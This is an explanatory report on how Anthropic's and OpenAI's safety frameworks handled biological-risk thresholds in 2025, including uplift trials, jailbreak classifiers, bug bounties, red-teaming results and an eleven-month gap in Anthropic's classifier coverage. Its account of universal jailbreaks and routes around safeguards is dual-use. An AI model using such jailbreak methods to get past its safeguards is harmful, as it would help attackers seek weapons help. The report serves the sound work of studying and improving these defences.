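# What the 2025 biological-risk safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI predict about conduct when AI automates AI research

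## How safety frameworks link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and pauses

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer commits to stronger protections once its models reach a dangerous level of ability. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require more protection. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

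In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released three models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had crossed their biological thresholds. Neither company had established that its models had done so. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code for its user, in July, and GPT-5 in August. If the same companies were unsure whether a model could automate AI research, would they again add safeguards and release it, or would they hold it back? The answer depends partly on what they had promised to do.

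### From a test result to a protection

Under every framework of this kind, the developer promises to test a model, compare the results with a threshold, apply the protections that the threshold requires, and hold the model back if those protections are not ready. Much depends on the details, especially on who bears the burden of proof.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic began with a quick check of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. A full assessment was required if effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months of gains from fine-tuning and better prompting had accumulated. Effective compute combines the raw computation spent on training with improvements in algorithms. In the full assessment, Anthropic had to map the ways an attacker could use the model, run tests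 that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and forecast informally whether the scores would rise before the next round. Its testers worked on versions without safety training, since a refusal can hide an ability, and had to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would use.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, its policy was to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, it anticipated a long period in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but could not rule out the risk either. Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's protections on this basis, without a finding that the model has crossed it. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it presented this as a choice, writing that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of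 caution". But in the same announcement it acknowledged that a model must get the higher protections if the company has not yet found it to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and the policy's wording fits a duty better than a choice.

The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), consist of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard aims to make a model hard to misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this mainly as defence against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get a model past its safeguards across many requests. The Security Standard guards the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without protections. It covers criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically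 target Anthropic. Eight days before the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic amended this standard so that it no longer covered insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. The amendment was narrow and Anthropic published it in a change log, but the company was changing a standard that it had to meet itself.

Once both halves were in place, Anthropic still had to confirm that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4, before releasing it.

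The corresponding document for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

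Before a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges all the evidence together. OpenAI wrote no equivalent of Anthropic's default for doubtful cases, though it regarded any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do and promised to start work on safeguards once a crossing looked likely. When it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, it was using its judgement rather than following a stated rule. This matters for forecasts because OpenAI would have to make the same judgement again next time.

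### The biological thresholds

Anthropic called its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly assist "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. Anthropic judged this by uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. It compared what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had money and up to a year, but no expertise at the start.

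The policy still worded the definition in two ways. Its main table refers to help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while its appendix uses "or" instead of "and". A model that helped only with production would therefore meet the appendix's definition but arguably not the main table's.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This category excludes nuclear and radiological weapons. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological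 threat through connected equipment without human intervention. Anthropic's higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold cover nearly the same danger, that a model could help someone with a student's grounding in science build a weapon. Neither quantifies how much help is "significant", and it is hard to see how a tester could measure that without letting novices try to build one. Anthropic conceded in its footnotes that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. With definitions this imprecise, it isn't surprising that neither company could confirm that a model had crossed its threshold.

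### When the protections are not ready

Anthropic could still have released Opus 4 in May 2025 if the ASL-3 protections had been missing. Its policy allowed interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance as the full standard and were merely faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's examples include blocking some responses, 
handing questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, and keeping the weights on an isolated network. Only if interim measures fell short would Anthropic have to replace the deployed model with one below the threshold or, if the failure was in security, delete the weights. It expected to need such steps rarely.

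Anthropic's explicit duty to pause applied to training. If a model needed ASL-3 security, the company promised not to train another model at least as capable until that security was in place. It also promised to stop a run already under way if monitoring showed that the new model had reached the same level of capability. Once the security was in place, training could continue even without the protections against misuse.

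At High, OpenAI's rule was not to deploy a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For biology, the safeguards against misuse had to be ready before external deployment, so OpenAI could keep developing the model and using it in-house under the required security controls. At Critical, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 this halt was something of a placeholder, because OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

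At both companies, crossing the lower biological threshold required protections but not, in itself, a pause. The pause rules applied at Anthropic if security was missing, and at OpenAI if the model had reached the higher level. In 2025 both companies judged that their protections were ready and that their models were below the higher level, so the three releases did not test the pause rules.

Both companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The UK government announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to this. Anthropic lists the same commitments among those that its policy helps to satisfy. The text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reserves this promise for "the extreme" and leaves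 the companies to assess the remaining risk.

Both companies allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival lacked comparable ones. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's conditions are stricter. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has already developed or released a system past such a threshold without comparable safeguards, announce its own adjustment, find that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. A pause hurts a company most when its competitors continue, which is also when these exceptions are most likely to matter.

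### A scale of responses

What a developer can do with a worrying model runs from nothing at all to a full stop.

| Response | What the developer does | Place in the mid-2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Releases the model under existing protections | Open to both if the model is below the threshold |
| Safeguards and release | Adds the threshold's protections and releases widely | The normal course for both at CBRN-3 or High |
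| Restricted release | Gives the model, or a less guarded version, to vetted users only | Anthropic's "trusted users"; OpenAI's "trust-based access" |
| Internal use only | Keeps the model for its own staff and systems | Open to both, with security and, at Anthropic, controls on staff use |
| Delay | Postpones a step for a fixed or expected time | No rule of its own; further testing could cause one |
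| Pause | Stops training, deployment or internal use until it meets a stated safety condition | Anthropic without ASL-3 security; OpenAI at Critical |

All three releases of 2025 belong in the row for safeguards and release. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help novices, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes the same statement about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI staff member called it "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations". The remark does not mention the option of holding the model back.

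The order of the rows suits biological misuse better than research automation. Keeping a model in-house removes most of the danger that an outsider will use it to make a weapon. But a model that speeds up AI research does that work inside the company, so the main hazard may lie in internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the public has access). Both frameworks attach different requirements to their thresholds for AI that can do or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's include an affirmative case, a written argument with evidence that the model's risks are acceptably low.

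Companies also use the word "pause" loosely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses it for a two-week stop in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while the company hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. That stop falls between a delay and a pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run is closer to a pause in the strict sense, because the company put it on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended.

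### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model was safely below a threshold, whether the protections were sufficient, and whether to release the model. The officer is a staff member responsible for making sure the company designs and carries out the policy well. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, but they did not need approval from either. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Trust.

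OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

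*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) grades OpenAI's clauses by how strongly they bind. It concludes that OpenAI requests certain evaluations without requiring any, and that its chief executive may override every safety recommendation. The paper is right about the recommendations, although on paper the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and few voluntary policies would pass so strict a test. The newsletter ailabwatch made a narrower complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It said version 2 is better organised than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. This complaint is more damaging for anyone trying to predict a release, since OpenAI can interpret "sufficiently minimize"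 very loosely.

California's Senate Bill 53 has since narrowed the companies' freedom somewhat. METR notes that the law requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and review their safeguards both before deploying a model and before using it extensively in-house. But developers still set the thresholds themselves. Because so much is left to a few executives, their past conduct is probably a better guide to what they will do than the wording of the rules.

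### Dates

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.
- 14 May 2025: Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.
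- 7 August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model the same way.
- 10 February 2026: Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had found the model below its research-automation threshold but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports, periodic published assessments of the risks of its models.
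- 28 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI disclosed the two-week stop in training and the hold on its largest planned run.

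## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to build its ASL-3 protections before it had a model that might need them. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for Anthropic to release it under the baseline protections, ASL-2. Under these, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and defends its weights against opportunistic thieves. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold soon. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed those protections. It wanted them ready before its policy required them, and it expected the first version to need a lot of correcting.

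Opus 4 then clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the higher CBRN-4 threshold but not CBRN-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

In TIME, Perrigo (2025) called the launch the first real test of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's early start made the test easier, because the company never had to choose between launching the model and following the policy.

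### The biological tests

In its system card, the technical report published with the two Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold for dangerous capabilities, while a high score on a rule-in test shows that the model has crossed it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Once Opus 4 began to score well on the rule-out tests, Anthropic could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, and it had few ways to show that the model had crossed it.

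The threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic based its decision on biological risk. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish those results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that biology takes priority because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to get.

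The most informative test was an uplift trial. Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

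The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. To measure uplift, Anthropic divides each model group's average by the control group's, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The ratio for 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested in an earlier round and regraded, was 1.53. All participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors.

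Anthropic's threat analysis set the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the level of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 scored 2.53, below the limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic could have cited the score as a reason to skip the extra protections, so this judgment is good evidence that it was being cautious.

The caution was justified, because the results are imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on the average score of each group. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86, over the limit. The trial also could not have reached the upper mark of 5, however dangerous the model was, because with a control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

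Anthropic also called trials that test written plans much weaker proxies for real attacks, which depend on materials, persistence and hands-on skill as well. In 2024 it had run a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic protocols, and had seen no benefit from Claude. But the people with only the internet did surprisingly well too, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts think. The trial was too small and basic to settle that, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study. Still, few developers had gathered even this much evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic.

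The other results were mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. In two long virology exercises, a model had to use software tools to complete a series of linked design and protocol tasks. Anthropic decided that a score below 50% would rule the threshold out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would require further evaluation.

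| Test | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology exercise 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology exercise 2, any success in five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
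| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Getting DNA orders past screening | A workable design that also escapes several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory knowledge (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four parts | Close on three | At or above on three |

On the first virology exercise, Opus 4 scored above the mark for concluding that a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote only that the result increased its concern. The evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was therefore stronger than the phrase "could not rule out" suggests. The result doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, because the score was the best of five attempts on one exercise and most of the improvement came in one part of the task.

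Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores in the table fall in the middle zone, so that exercise did not rule out the threshold for Sonnet 4 either. Anthropic put more weight on the model's lower uplift and on Deloitte's view that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4 and about as capable as 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also acknowledged that the uplift trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Its conclusion was reasonable, but it rested on an overall judgement rather than on the scores alone.

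Anthropic could learn little from two of the tests. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 scored slightly below 3.7 Sonnet's 18, and Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. On the virology questions with images, 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts, so another passing score couldn't show whether Opus 4 was more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the same problem across the field. Models went from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind.

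Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 was thinner. One biosecurity expert questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Opus 4 scored clearly below the lower threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, though some of the tasks were flawed because a model could find the answers in published work. On questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.41, but Anthropic had not been able to decide what score would be worrying. All three comparisons suggest little change from the previous model, which supports Anthropic's conclusion, although none of them would be convincing alone.

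At launch, Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if it found the model was below the threshold. More than a year later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company was instead acting as though its models had crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons.

### How the protections work

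Anthropic's policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" Claude Opus 4's dangerous capabilities. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a duty to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build a biological weapon and to create significant obstacles to them. The report acknowledges that a stricter reading might require protection against unlikely routes too, or protection that never fails. Anthropic rejected that reading because it judged that the burden would outweigh the benefit.

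Anthropic concentrated on making universal jailbreaks rare, which before these protections were easy to find for most AI models. Anthropic and the experts it consulted assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting one forbidden answer by luck would therefore not help an attacker much, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak could keep getting them.

The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what a user sends and what Claude writes, and can block an exchange as it happens. Anthropic described three kinds of use: prohibited, permissible but close to the danger, and clearly harmless. It generated artificial examples of each kind from these descriptions, then trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

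Most of the evidence that the protections work came from earlier versions of them. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. They took about 50 hours on average, and each took at least 33. The jailbroken answers tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model's, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

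The production classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. In Anthropic's tests, a near-final version blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised forms of 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of attacks collected in an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. These high rates measure defence only against attacks that Anthropic already knew about.

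Anthropic relied on finding and fixing new attacks quickly. More powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when speed matters less, though they cannot stop an answer that Claude has already given. A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal jailbreak. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials. When Anthropic learns of an attack, it can have a language model write many variations and retrain the classifiers on them. In a test of this method, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it could take days.

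Even so, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on up to 10–20% of days. It considered this tolerable because it assumed an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks, and because a jailbreak would probably make the answers worse. The argument depends heavily on the first reason, and Anthropic admitted that a novice might instead get a useful plan in a short session and then carry it out without the model.

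Some scientists need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from them after manually checking that it is legitimate, has sound information security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on for them.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the model weights. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice at careful companies. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review.

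The limits on outbound data are more unusual. The weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, so capping how fast data can leave the secure systems slows a thief down and gives the company time to notice. For illustration, copying out one terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days. The controls were preliminary at launch, and Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until undetected theft became very difficult. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10% that its policy anticipated.

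### What the protections leave out, and what they cost

Anthropic described the measures against misuse as narrow. It did not intend them to stop harm unrelated to these weapons, block jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a known nerve agent. It also acknowledged that its protection was weaker if an attacker needed only a little guidance or took a route to a weapon that Anthropic had not studied. It thought these cases were less likely but was not sure.

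The classifiers' drawbacks are harder to establish, because Anthropic disclosed only that they added a "moderate" amount of computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the earlier research system added 23% to the computing needed to run a model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, or about one request in 260. The paper says these drawbacks limited the system's practical use, and presents a replacement that needs much less computing. Opus 4's classifiers were smaller than the research version and blocked fewer harmless requests, so their drawbacks were probably less severe.

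An average across all users understates the burden on biologists, because a researcher whose ordinary work resembles dangerous work will meet many more refusals than a typical user. When Anthropic tested its method of retraining against new jailbreaks, the share of graduate-level biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, though these questions were unusually difficult. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later responded to this problem on another model by consulting experts, redrawing the boundary between allowed and forbidden content, and retraining the classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

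These costs are real but modest. Anthropic could pay them and still sell the model to almost everyone who wanted it.

### Two rule changes before the launch

Anthropic changed its policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Opus 4. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped an earlier promise to define ASL-4 before Anthropic had models at ASL-3. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company only has to describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trains or deploys a model that reaches it. For CBRN-4, Anthropic wrote that it expected to need ASL-4 protections and would describe them in a future update.

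Anthropic presented version 2.1 as a set of minor clarifications. The company had added the CBRN-4 threshold, split its research-automation threshold in two, and committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. It did not mention the earlier promise it had abandoned in its public summary. One argument for dropping that promise is that protections designed long before a danger appears may turn out to be the wrong ones. Anthropic did have a written CBRN-4 threshold to test Opus 4 against, although the threshold was less than two months old and the company called its work on that level preliminary.

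But the old promise was useful because it made Anthropic write demanding rules while no product depended on them. Without it, Anthropic could launch its first ASL-3 model before defining ASL-4, and could end up writing the ASL-4 rules with a finished model waiting for release. This probably made little difference for Opus 4, which seemed to be well below the CBRN-4 threshold, but it would matter much more for a model close to that threshold.

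Version 2.2 followed on 14 May. The security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, but the new version excluded all insiders whom Anthropic classed as sophisticated. The label is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill, so the exclusion covers the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic also called this a minor revision. It promised to keep improving its defences against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels, and the rule requiring a second person's approval already makes theft by one employee harder. The policy's general reason for leaving some attackers out of scope is that the model should not add much to their ability to do harm. That reason applies to a state with its own weapons scientists, but not to an employee, who may know nothing about biology and could pass the weights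 to someone else.

The timing is open to a broader objection, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised about later changes to Anthropic's thresholds in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that a company makes such commitments in advance because it will find excuses once it is rushing towards a release. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending. Anthropic made its change eight days before a launch, so that higher bar would apply. The company may well have had a good case for leaving insiders out, but the case would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it months earlier, or had said whether it could have met the old standard.

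### Eleven months without classifiers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that the classifiers in its ASL-3 protections had not blocked anything on the platforms its contractors used. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. Like other developers, Anthropic pays contractors through outside vendors to converse with its models and judge the answers, and uses the results in training. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account of the disclosure.

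The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have recorded suspicious requests for later review, which hid the failure. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these workers, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. In effect, 50,000 people had the kind of exemption that Anthropic was supposed to grant only after checking each organisation by hand.

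In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected periods without working classifiers to be rare, and that it would regard them as somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was available. It also promised to keep testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. Those tests did not find the gap for eleven months, probably because nobody had thought to check the contractor platforms. Anthropic later admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open.

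After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, search the human side of the conversations for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

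That conclusion is plausible, and it follows from Anthropic's original assumption that a novice needs sustained help. But the review relied on one model to choose which transcripts people would read. Reading those transcripts shows how often the model raised a false alarm, but not how much it missed.

Anthropic also revised its February assessment of the risk from its models in this area from very low to low. More importantly, it admitted that the discovery makes other, similar failures more likely than it had thought. It had already found a second failure on the same platforms in April 2026, when it learned that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers to block misuse. The company contained the problem within 90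 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), treated the gap as serious whatever the review found, because the failed control had also stopped producing its own records. It also noted that the security standard's exclusions were still in place, and that Anthropic said no leading developer could yet defend against the most capable state attackers. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that Anthropic chose to reveal so many. Both reactions are fair. Anthropic was candid about the gap, but for most of the first year both the public and the company were wrong about how widely the protections applied.

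### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

The CBRN-3 threshold concerned AI that could help people with basic training. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which could do more damage than known ones. The company revised that threshold on 26 May 2026. According to The Next Web, it had covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

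The new threshold is considerably higher. A model can help a skilled team significantly, by saving it months of work, without replacing the team's experts. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it hard to avoid treating these models as having crossed the threshold.

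Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". That may be right, since few people have the expertise to design a new weapon, and a model that could stand in for them would remove an important obstacle. Mowshowitz agrees that this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring all the other ways a model might help. Mowshowitz also predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or otherwise get around it.

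Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 when it was unsure whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. For novel weapons, however, it narrowed the threshold's definition less than three months before reporting that its models might provide the kind of help the old definition described. Anthropic has not shown that any model was about to require a decision under the old definition in May, so its motive for the change remains uncertain. In August, it rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but according to ai.rud.is, it attached substantial uncertainty to that rating.

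## OpenAI's High biological classification of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI was also unsure about its models in the spring of 2025, but at first it classified them as below High. In April it released o3, a reasoning model that can browse the web and run code, and the smaller o4-mini. They were its first models under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and the Safety Advisory Group decided that neither reached High in any category. OpenAI had found that both models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it considered this a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. Several tests also suggested that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and the company expected to cross the threshold soon.

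Because o3 was below High, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it argues that its protections are strong enough. It deployed some protections anyway and invested more in building others. Fortune (2025) reported that by June, OpenAI executives were telling Axios that upcoming models would reach High.

ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI classified as High. On 17 July, OpenAI announced that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold. It did the same with gpt-5-thinking on 7 August.

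### The tests of ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family of models as o3. It combines the web research of deep research with the browser control of Operator, two earlier OpenAI products. In several tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version trained to answer without refusing. Four of the tests were written exams.

| Exam | Human scores for comparison | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|---|
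| Long questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing |
| 350 virology questions with images | Average of 40% | Above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faults in published laboratory protocols | Median scientist 42%, consensus of scientists 54% | Higher than earlier models, but below both marks |
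| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80th percentile of PhD scientists 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two marks |

None of these results clearly separates ChatGPT agent from o3. ChatGPT agent did best on the faulty-protocol exam, where it beat every earlier model but still scored below the median scientist. In April, OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 43% on that exam, just above the median. By July, OpenAI had done more to exclude answers that the model could have looked up, and o3's score had dropped below the median too. So when OpenAI decided to act, this exam provided weaker evidence than it had in April that o3 was close to the threshold.

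Outside experts saw more of a difference. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better on those that draw on many sources. On ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This is a very small sample, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model. But its testers also reported some qualitatively new abilities that would help an attacker. The agent was better at finding obscure publications, and it could handle a complex, multi-part request in a single conversation.

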